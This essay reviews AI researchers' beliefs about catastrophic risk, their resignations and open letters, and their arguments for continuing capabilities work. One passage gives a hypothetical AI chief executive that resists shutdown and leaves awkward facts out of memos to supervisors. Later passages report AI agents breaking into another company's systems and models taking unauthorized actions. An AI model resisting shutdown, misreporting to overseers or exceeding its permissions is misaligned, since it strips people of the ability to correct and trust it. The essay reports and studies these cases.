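In their 14 main questions, the interviewers never asked whether interviewees felt responsible for the risk or would refuse work that added to it. They first asked what had brought interviewees to their research and what motivated them, but the published results cover only forecasts, risks and policies. Later, they asked how "we" could reduce the risks and which limits should trigger a response from developers or governments. Unsurprisingly, interviewees mostly answered with proposals for institutions. Almost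 all favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, but they disagreed about whether fixed "red lines" would work. They might have given very different answers if asked what would make them stop working on AI.

Field's essay adds some evidence that the concern is widespread, noting that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies have signed the letter about pacing automated AI development since the interviews took place. Field also proposes that the US government regularly interview researchers at the top companies, anonymously, to learn what they expect independently of their employers' public statements. These interviews could also ask researchers about their own work.

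### Two arguments put to researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and later published the findings and most of the transcripts on a website called *Interviews*. Gates selected 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety. Gates wrote in a LessWrong comment that the response rate was generally very low, which biased the sample towards friendly people.

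*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a post introducing the first 11 transcripts, describes conversations of 40 to 60 minutes in which Gates asked for researchers' opinions and also presented reasons to worry about long-term risks. The first of two central arguments was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates used the example of an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and explained that nobody yet knows how to turn such wishes into a precise mathematical goal. The second argument was that these systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. For instance, if the AI chief executive needed human approval for its plans, it might leave awkward facts out of its memo to its supervisors.

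For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers agreed with it at some point in the conversation, though many raised objections. Some replied that humans also often fail to do what others intended, or that a system's goals need not match its designers' perfectly. Others expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, to catch faults by testing systems before release, or to avoid giving AI a goal that would make it resist being shut down.

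Objections of this last kind are partly predictions about what other people will do. A researcher who believes that developers will test a system properly has a reason both to think the risk is small and to leave managing it to them. Both reasons fail if the developers are relying on someone else to do the testing.

Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, but nearly all of those 13 said they would first need to learn more, find a specific research question or have some incentive. Those who were not interested said they had other priorities and skills, wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems, or were not at the forefront of such research. Interest was probably lower across the whole group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments.

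Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had affected them, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 people (15%) said it had led them to take any new action in their work. Of the 13 researchers who had said during the interview that they were interested in alignment research, 11 answered the follow-up question, and all 11 said they had done nothing new.

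Chance could explain that result. If each of the 11 had been as likely to act as everyone else (15%), all of them would have answered "no" about one time in six. The finding that far more people changed their beliefs than their work is more reliable, though it relies on self-reports. A "new action" could have been anything from reading a paper to abandoning a project, so the 12 cannot be assumed to have given up capabilities work. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, when only 41% of the participants had heard of AI alignment. Similar interviews might have less effect on researchers who have since heard the arguments many times.

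### Thinking about harm from one's own research

Other interviewers have asked researchers directly about the effects of their own work, though not about extinction. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. Nine of the scientists worked mainly in AI. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had already seen their own research cause some. Yet none tried to anticipate such consequences as a regular part of their research. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none.

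The researchers interviewed usually considered possible harm only when a grant application, ethics form or conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. One switched topics after reading Reddit comments about a project. Three described ending a project or dropping an idea because of its consequences, although abandoning one of several ideas is much easier than leaving a job.

Lack of time was one obstacle, since universities reward researchers for publishing quickly. Another was that many interviewees saw nothing worrying in their own work. Do and colleagues found that interviewees tended to treat good intentions as a safeguard. One said that "researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful". That is no doubt true, but good intentions do little to prevent unintended harm.

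Researchers in industry have less reason to think their work will stay in the laboratory. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 of them and found that a culture of speed and innovation, misconceptions about what counts as societal impact and a lack of support discouraged them from examining possible harm. Some also feared retribution if they spoke out. Studies of engineers inside companies examine this problem in more detail.

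In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words and used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones. About 10% of papers, and 25% of theoretical papers, effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable", which the rules allowed.

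OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had the longest impact statement, at 4,337 words, about 25 times the average. The paper also presented one of the year's most important advances in capabilities, which shows that researchers can write at length about possible harm and still keep building.

The statements are weaker evidence of what researchers really think than interviews are. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that authors had little guidance and no clear explanation of what the statements were for. The paper adds that authors short of time will probably put their research first, especially if the statement has little effect on whether the conference accepts their paper. Authors also had an incentive to play down harms in front of reviewers. In 2021, the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which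 still asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects.

### Leaving the problem to someone else

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). Many struggled to decide who was responsible for AI's effects on society. Some described responsibility as diffuse, while others urged developers to accept it. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) analyses 300 statements by NeurIPS authors. Only 24% indicated who might be responsible for dealing with possible harm, and another 7% contained recommendations that weren't assigned to anyone. Some researchers who named someone accepted part of the responsibility themselves, but others pointed to companies, policymakers or the practitioners who would apply their methods.

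One team left the problem to users, writing that "it is also important for the buyer to beware". Asking users to check that a method suits their purpose can be sensible, because they often know more than researchers about where it will be applied. But the same statement warned that the team's approximations might "fail without warning", and users would struggle to notice such a fault.

Researchers also pointed to whoever would develop their work further. Nearly all of Do and colleagues' interviewees thought their research was too early or too obscure to do serious harm by itself. One said that anyone who wanted to produce fake news on a large scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model". A team at NeurIPS similarly wrote that its improvement was unlikely to help people misuse "technology which is already available to anyone". Each claim may be true of a single paper, but a long series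 of small improvements can still produce a dangerous system. None of Do and colleagues' interviewees could say at what stage research like theirs would need a proper examination of its risks.

Some AI researchers leave risks to others, who may not examine them either. Many of the industry researchers whom Deng and colleagues interviewed left potential harms to the teams that would turn their research into products. In universities, junior researchers relied on their supervisors to spot problems, while several professors thought that ethics courses had prepared their students to do so.

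Some researchers also left responsibility to regulators and ethics committees. One PhD student in Do and colleagues' study described colleagues who "do research and then let policymakers or someone else think" about its effects. Researchers may find this attitude easier to report in colleagues than to admit to themselves. Another interviewee trusted the university's ethics board: "The whole point of the IRB is that we're doing things ethically, right?" An IRB, or institutional review board, protects people who take part in research. US rules specifically bar these boards from considering a study's wider effects on society, so the review this researcher relied on did not cover those effects.

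Researchers who told Gates they would not work on alignment felt that it was "not their problem to address", according to the project's summary. A computer vision specialist may be right that a safety specialist would do the research better. That is a good reason not to switch to alignment research, but it doesn't settle whether to continue capabilities work, which can add to the problem safety specialists are trying to solve. Gates's summary does not separate these two decisions, and a researcher can easily assume that making the first also settles the second.

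While others passed the responsibility on, some of Do and colleagues' interviewees said that researchers must answer for the technology they create. One new professor of AI and robotics accepted a responsibility but felt "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Another appeal to conscience would achieve little for researchers in that position. Many interviewees wanted practical help instead, such as guidelines, examples of past mistakes and colleagues with different expertise.

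## What AI researchers have done: resignations, open letters and staying on

Most of the researchers who told interviewers that their work might cause harm had changed little about it. Some AI researchers have gone further by resigning in public or signing open letters, while others have said that AI could kill everyone and stayed in their jobs. These actions are better evidence than survey answers of what people will give up, even if the actions achieved nothing.

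### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence.

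Nolan reports that Coxon accused OpenAI's staff of failing to grasp what was at stake for civilization. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were trying to be first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes later posts in which Coxon objected to a private company launching the final stage of AI development. Coxon also wrote that the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Stanciuc explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on them, though he did not call it fake.

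Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, adds that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected it to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He told Mills that the pressure to win and the growing difficulty of monitoring models had brought him to breaking point. Coxon left mainly over what he thought would happen next, unlike most whistleblowers, who usually report something their employer has already done.

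Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their shares outright. Coxon left after four, giving up all his Anthropic equity but keeping his equity in OpenAI. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares before leaving. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry, which would have cost him far more than moving to another lab. Still, a young researcher with OpenAI shares can probably make such a decision more easily than a colleague whose right to stay in the country depends on the job.

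Before he resigned, Coxon may have been the clearest known example of a researcher who feared AI and kept building it. He worked on capabilities, and had known the argument that AI could destroy humanity since he came across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) repeats a former colleague's description of him as a "normal researcher", and portrays him as understanding the risks much as his peers did. If that is right, many of his former colleagues may also fear the technology they are building. But nobody seems to have recorded when his own fear became serious.

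Coxon has not called on everyone else to refuse such work. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) describes a talk at Stanford on 9 November in which Coxon called for political pressure on governments and for limiting training to 5% of AI computing. He thought organizing nationally was more effective than protesting at individual companies. When his host asked for career advice for students, he said the technically minded had about a year left to contribute to AI development at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the research. He may have meant this more as a forecast than a recommendation, but he did not tell students to stay away from the labs.

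### The colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Hubinger replied to Coxon within 90 minutes of the thread appearing. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote. Besides giving his estimate of more than 10%, he said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Marks posted his own thread in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that researchers can only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour and have no reliable way to align them.

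Hubinger's post is unusually direct evidence, because it shows one person estimating the risk as high while continuing to work at a frontier lab. But he and Marks both do safety work, so staying in their jobs is consistent with their fear. Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority may be better evidence about capabilities work, since senior employees include the people who direct it, though "more concerned" could mean they put the risk at 2% or at 50%.

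Other current and former staff spoke out in the same month. Zeteo's openly hostile article *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected many of their posts. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, filmed others for a project that Reuters covered in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, which ran in The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

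| Person | Position in September 2026 | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | The chance of human extinction from AI is at least 10% |
| Anna Wang | Technical staff, Anthropic | No viable scientific plan exists for the risks of self-improving AI |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Unsure of the chance of extinction, but finds the pace "frankly terrifying" |
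| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist, OpenAI | No lab has solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |

Nanda and Hubinger, who both gave numbers, do safety research. Labs hire safety researchers to think about catastrophe, so a high estimate hardly embarrasses them. A pretraining engineer who published the same estimate would invite the question of why they were still doing pretraining. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) includes a post in which Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. If he is right, public statements understate how worried capabilities staff are. This is one person's account, though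 he had worked among them.

Among leaders of capabilities research, Pachocki comes closest to saying publicly that the work is becoming too dangerous. Nolan reports that on 28 August, shortly before Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. But his position would still let the company continue at full speed for a while, and OpenAI had already paused parts of its development after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He also gave no probability, so readers can't tell how large a risk he thinks he is taking.

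Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% higher chance that humanity survives, and that he expected many colleagues would too. Zeteo asked sarcastically whether they would do so once Anthropic sold shares to the public, but overlooked his condition that the sacrifice would improve humanity's chances. Nobody can make that trade, so an employee who thinks resigning would achieve nothing can sincerely make such an offer and stay. The offer doesn't show what he would sacrifice for the much smaller effect that one person's departure might have.

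Few of these people wrote about their own responsibility. Coxon said that companies were acting irresponsibly, and Marks explained why companies keep building. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of a nonprofit, spoke about his own, telling Reuters, "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct." This is a forward-looking responsibility, but a researcher can fulfil it by speaking plainly, without giving up any work.

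### Pacing the Frontier

Far more lab employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of 28 July that asks the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them.

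The request does not commit any signatory to stop work. For it to lead to a slowdown, the government would have to support the effort, the effort would have to produce usable tools, and somebody would then have to decide to use them. The signatories wrote only that society "may need the option to buy time".

More than 1,100 people had signed the statement when it came out, and its website listed 1,386 signatories by the middle of September. Roughly four in five of those signatories had therefore signed without waiting to see how the public or their employers would react.

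The signatories' share of staff is much harder to estimate, because the website does not list how many people were eligible. Published headcounts would not be enough to work it out, since Google and Meta employ many people who do not work on frontier models, and some signatories work at smaller companies such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. As an illustration, 1,386 signatures would be about 14% of eligible staff if there were 10,000 of them, but under 5% if there were 30,000. People who did not sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the statement.

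The signatories included Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, OpenAI chief research officer Mark Chen and Anthropic chief science officer Jared Kaplan. Unlike Hubinger's post, the statement therefore shows that some people in charge of making AI more capable publicly accept that it could escape human control. They called this "a real risk" without estimating its size.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the statement. Because their own leaders had signed, employees risked much less by signing than they would have by demanding that their company halt a training run. The statement is therefore good evidence that many staff are worried, but weak evidence that they would defy an employer.

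The signatories wrote that they addressed governments because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Many researchers give the same argument about racing as their reason for continuing. Some also wanted the companies themselves to act. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Irving told Reuters that AI companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down".

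People who disagree about what should happen next can also sign the same request to government. One signer may want a ban, while another wants an emergency power to stop AI development that may never be used. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, commented that such measures work only if they are international, and that doing them badly could make things worse. Many of these people would probably not have signed a pledge to stop work.

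Company leaders who sign a call for tools to slow AI development can still pursue that development themselves. In October, Anthropic published its S-1, the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Amodei could consistently hold that a slowdown helps only if everyone joins it. In that case, his signature shows what he wants all the labs to do together, but not how much his own company would sacrifice.

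### Refusing a contract and refusing to build

AI workers have organized against particular customers and uses more readily than against capabilities work itself. In 2018, Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. According to press reports from that spring, nearly 4,000 employees signed the letter and about a dozen resigned over the project.

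That is about one resignation for every 300 signatures, whereas 31% of conference authors told Zhang and colleagues they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Maven's software analysed video and did not fire at anyone, and threats to resign rarely become public. Google also announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, which removed the reason to leave for anyone still considering it. Even so, few employees resigned while the dispute lasted.

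In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight, and Anthropic refused. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter, reported by TechRadar, urging their own companies to hold to similar limits. They sided with a competitor against a powerful customer, but they objected to two uses of the models, not to making the models more capable.

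A company can meet such a demand and keep its main business, but a frontier lab that stopped capabilities work would be giving its main business up. Managers also have to sign or refuse a contract at a definite time, so an employee who objects knows when to speak. Capabilities improve gradually over a long series of models, and an engineer who intends to stop before the dangerous one has to work out which one that is. Coxon could describe the pressures that made him leave, but he could not point to a single decision that had crossed a line.

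People also seem to judge the two kinds of refusal by different standards. The Google employees could insist that Google should have no part in analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, even if another contractor could do the work. When researchers discuss capabilities work, they more often ask whether refusing would lower the total risk. By that standard, one person's refusal looks nearly worthless, because somebody else would take the job.

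It isn't obvious why the standards should differ. If an engineer should not help build a weapon that another company would build anyway, the same reasoning could apply to a system that the engineer thinks may kill everyone. One difference is that a weapon is meant to harm people, whereas the developers of a language model hope it will harm nobody. This makes capabilities work easier to accept, and many people would say more justifiable, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

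### Refusals that leave no record

Coxon's first post had 169 million views after five days. paddo compares this with about 6 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon had also prepared for attention by giving the Wall Street Journal an interview, which it published 18 minutes before the thread began. Most people who leave a job don't publicize it. A researcher who declines an offer from a frontier lab or asks for a transfer to safety work may tell only a few friends.

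Such quiet decisions could greatly outnumber the public ones. Suppose that 500 people who fear catastrophe have the skills for capabilities work at a frontier lab. 400 of them turn the work down and 100 take it, and ten of those 100 later resign in public. An observer who looks only at the people who took the work will conclude that one worried researcher in ten refused, but the true figure is 410 out of 500, or 82%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the share who refused may be much lower, but a count of resignations cannot rule out a share this high.

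Some people also join or start AI labs because they fear the risks. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, presenting it as the more responsible developer. Researchers who leave one lab often join another. Leike, who also left OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee. A researcher who resigns has therefore rejected an employer but may not have given up capabilities work, which only becomes clear from what they do next.

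The mix of people at a lab can change as it grows. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension between effective altruists and employees hoping to gain from the sale of shares, and a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. If the most worried employees leave and people drawn mainly by money replace them, the staff will become less worried without anyone changing their mind. Marks reports that the most senior people, many of whom have stayed for years, are the most concerned. This counts against a strong version of the effect, because senior people should be the least concerned if worried employees usually left.

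Statements by people who stay are selective too. Before publishing the essay about his move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, Carlsmith showed it to communications staff at both organizations, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself. Others may soften what they write or decide not to publish it. Staff content with their work have little reason to post about it, so outsiders hear mostly from people with strong feelings and enough security to express them.

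Some employees may also be willing to leave but not yet ready. Coxon said at Stanford that the labs pay "lip service" to slowing down because they fear a "mass exodus" of staff. He distrusts the labs' executives and was guessing at their motives. If he is right, the executives think many of their researchers would refuse to continue under some conditions, and those researchers won't appear in any list of resignations until those conditions arise.

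## Arguments researchers give for continuing

Researchers who fear AI and keep building it can argue that someone else would do the same work, that careful people should be the ones at the frontier, that the benefits justify the risk, that they have more influence inside a lab than outside it, or that their own work adds nothing to the danger. Whether any of these arguments is sound does not depend on whether the person who gives it is sincere or stays for the money.

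### Someone else would do it

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible, said in 2023 that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it. Fortune (2023) reports that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the philosopher William MacAskill makes a serious argument out of the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. He imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, someone slightly less able would have saved nine, so she saves only one extra life a week. He applies the same reasoning to harm, arguing that an engineer who worries about the climate and joins a petrochemical company leaves nobody worse off if her replacement would have caused at least as much pollution. MacAskill's engineer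 also has a positive reason to take the job, because she gives away much of her salary. An AI researcher who keeps the salary can use only the part of the argument about harm.

Suppose a person's work adds risk *s*, the employer would fill the post with probability *p* if that person refused it, and the replacement's work would be *q* times as dangerous. Taking the job then raises the total risk by *s*(1 − *pq*).

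Suppose that 2,000 researchers together add 2 percentage points to the probability of human extinction. Each researcher's equal share is 1 in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. If a replacement would certainly take the job and do 90% of the same work, the difference one researcher makes is 1 in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

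| Assumption | *p* | *q* | Added risk, per million | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement does 90% of the same work | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 8,000 |
| Replacement is much less able | 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 32,000 |
| Post might stay empty | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 22,400 |
| Replacement is less careful | 1 | 1.2 | −2 | −16,000 |
| Replacement is less careful, but post might stay empty | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3,200 |

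If the replacement's work would be 20% more dangerous, taking the job saves 16,000 expected lives instead of costing lives. But if there is also a one-in-five chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, taking it costs lives again. Anyone who argues that a worse person would get the job therefore has to be fairly sure that the job would be filled.

80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on how to do good with their careers, used to present replaceability, the idea that someone else would do the job anyway, as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologized for oversimplifying the idea. Employers often say they find it hard to hire, so a post may stay empty if one person turns it down, and the best candidate may be far better than the next. Even if a replacement would do half the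 harm, the other half may still be a great harm. Many moral theories also forbid harming someone who would have been harmed anyway, for example by shooting a person whom a hitman is about to shoot.

The formula also leaves out what each person would otherwise do. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) points out that the replacement leaves another job, which a third person may fill, and so on. If the replacement would otherwise have done safety work, that is a reason to take the capabilities job, because refusing it pulls someone away from safety. But if the person deciding could instead lower the risk by 3 in a million in a safety job, choosing capabilities work means another 24,000 expected deaths on top of the original 8,000.

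### From a small share to no responsibility

A chance of 1 in a million may seem too small to make anyone responsible. Kagan (2011) describes the general puzzle that an act has bad results if enough people do it, yet it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does. Philosopher Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; published in Polish as Glover, 2003) examines the same puzzle and opens with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better not to have the programme, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't.

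Glover separates the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none. He argues against the first with an example in which 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of 100 plates, which hold 100 beans apiece. Each leaves convinced that he has harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. If 2,000 researchers together add 2 percentage points of risk, their contributions cannot all be zero.

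*Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on Glover's paper, explains a related mistake that Glover calls a size illusion. A donor concludes that her gift will do no good because it will not end a famine, though it may save someone's life. A researcher can make the same mistake about harm when she compares her own output with the whole AI industry's.

Small probabilities need a slightly different answer, which Parfit (1984) gives in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* on mistakes in moral mathematics. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about. But a nuclear engineer would be wrong to ignore the same chance of killing a million people, because the number of people at risk roughly offsets the low probability. The AI researcher in the example above adds the same one-in-a-million chance, with 8,000 times as many lives at stake.

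Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people should not ignore tiny effects on large numbers of others, but finds his three main arguments for this highly questionable. Her criticism concerns effects too slight for anyone to feel, such as an imperceptible increase in pain. Extinction is not such an effect, and Parfit himself thought it much harder to deny that a small chance is a chance than to deny that an imperceptible harm is a harm.

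Parfit also gives a reason to distrust the equal share of 1 in 100,000. He imagines four people who can save 100 trapped miners, but only if all four help. Dividing the credit equally gives each rescuer 25 lives, which suggests that one of them should leave if she could save 50 people elsewhere, but then all 100 miners would die. Similarly, if an AI project needed all 2,000 of its researchers, any one of them could remove the whole 2 percentage points of risk by refusing, whereas one refusal would remove none of it if the project needed only 1,500. The equal share makes sense as an average when a researcher doesn't know how many the project needs. If that number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2,000, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that her choice alone decides the outcome. Multiplying that chance by 2 percentage points gives 1 in 100,000.

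The hardest case is a researcher who makes no difference because someone equally good and careful would certainly replace her. Parfit describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Neither changes the outcome, but both act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together cause harm. Similarly, "someone else would do it" can be true of each AI researcher without being true of all of them together. A lab could replace one engineer who left, but it would struggle to find equally good replacements for 2,000 who left at once.

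Glover would not accept this as an argument against taking the job, because he thinks asking "what if everyone did that?" adds nothing once the question includes all the relevant facts, such as the qualified replacement waiting for the post. He thinks the case for refusing has to rest on side effects. A scientist who refuses could do useful research instead, make weapons work less respectable among colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. One refusal may also encourage others, which Glover calls a spiral. He admits that these effects will not always be enough, and that a scientist with little influence, a large family and almost no hope of other work might be right to join the weapons laboratory. Few engineers with the skills to train frontier models are likely to be in that position.

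On either philosopher's account, therefore, a person with a small share is still responsible. The small share can reduce how much she has to answer for, and the good her work does may outweigh what remains.

### Careful people at the frontier

The argument that careful people should build the most capable AI applies the replaceability argument to whole companies. Coxon says Anthropic's staff hold a version of this view. In Nolan's summary, they think they have the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. Stanciuc calls the labs' position a trap rather than hypocrisy.

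Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that companies see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing although both would prefer that neither did. Martin also finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented.

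Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how large the risk is. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models two developers who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI designs its own successors. A developer who starts gains a benefit of 1, but each process does expected damage *r* to both developers. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0.

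Starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other developer does, so each gains by starting if *r* is less than 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, so both would prefer that neither start if *r* is more than ½. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between ½ and 1. At *r* = ¾, for instance, both developers start and each loses ½, though each would have had 0 if neither had started.

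Conitzer then changes one assumption, supposing that self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and that nobody knows which. In that case, a second self-improvement process would add no risk to the first, so a developer whose rival has started one might as well start too.

| Expected damage from one process | If the damage adds up | If a second process adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
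| *r* below ½ | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| *r* between ½ and 1 | Both start, but would prefer that neither did | Both start, and both gain |
| *r* above 1 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does, and both prefer neither |

Conitzer compares the last case to a two-apartment house that may be made of extremely flammable material. Both tenants like candles. If either lights one and the material is flammable, the whole house burns down. A tenant living there alone would never take the risk, but if the neighbour is already burning candles, going without them protects nothing. Conitzer suggests that tenants might end up in this absurd situation by habit, after years of burning candles too small to start a fire. AI developers may likewise expect each other to continue because continuing used to be fairly safe.

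Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. If a second process did half as much damage as the first, a developer would gain from starting alone only if *r* was below 1, but would gain from following a rival if *r* was below 2. Between 1 and 2, each developer would willingly hold back if it could be sure the other would too, so they mainly need a way to check on each other. Most participants at an AI safety event that Conitzer attended in October 2026 would have put *r* well above 1.5. If they are right and the damage adds up, a rival's decision to start is no reason for a developer to start too.

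The model also assumes that developers care only about their own results. Someone who cared equally about both developers' results would start only if the benefit of 1 exceeded the total damage of 2*r*, that is, if *r* was below ½. A researcher who says she is racing for humanity's sake therefore cannot defend herself by pointing out that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because an impartial person would refuse to start in that case.

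She also needs a claim that Conitzer's game leaves out, that her company's system would be safer than a rival's and would take its place. Suppose a careless developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer's has a 10% chance. If the careful company enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But competition may make both companies hurry. If that raises their risks to 26% and 14%, the overall risk is 20% again, the same as if the careful company had stayed out.

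Nobody has measured these effects, and Coxon's fear that racing would make Anthropic cut corners was a prediction. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions, but that both were said to be working on more powerful models. Staff at several labs can each believe that their own lab is the most careful, though at most one lab can be.

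If developers are racing only because they fear each other, they should welcome an agreement to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for deliberately slowing the improvement of the best models, and Martin notes that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Their response fits a game in which everyone prefers that nobody start, but it is weak evidence because agreeing in public is easy. Some people at the event Conitzer attended, including Geoffrey Irving, rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma.

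### The benefits

The startup Recursive is devoted entirely to self-improving AI. On its website, which Conitzer quotes, the company promises a safe superintelligence that "expands the boundaries of human possibility". The serious argument behind such language is that AI could cure diseases and end poverty, and that refusing to build it would let people die whom AI could have saved. Many optimistic conference authors probably find this persuasive.

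MacAskill's paper offers some support for taking such a risk. He thinks it can be right to do something with harmful side effects if the harm is unintended and the benefit is far greater, as when a bomber destroys an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. But he doubts it would be right to kill 100 civilians to save 101. On this view, an expected benefit slightly larger than the expected harm would not justify building dangerous AI.

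The choice is also usually between building AI now and building it later, so the benefits at stake are mostly those lost through delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of a population of 8 billion. Even if AI could prevent all of these deaths, waiting a year would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A researcher who puts that chance at 10% might easily think a year of safety work could achieve this. She may be right to reply that stopping alone would not delay the technology by a year, but that reply relies on the race argument rather than on AI's benefits.

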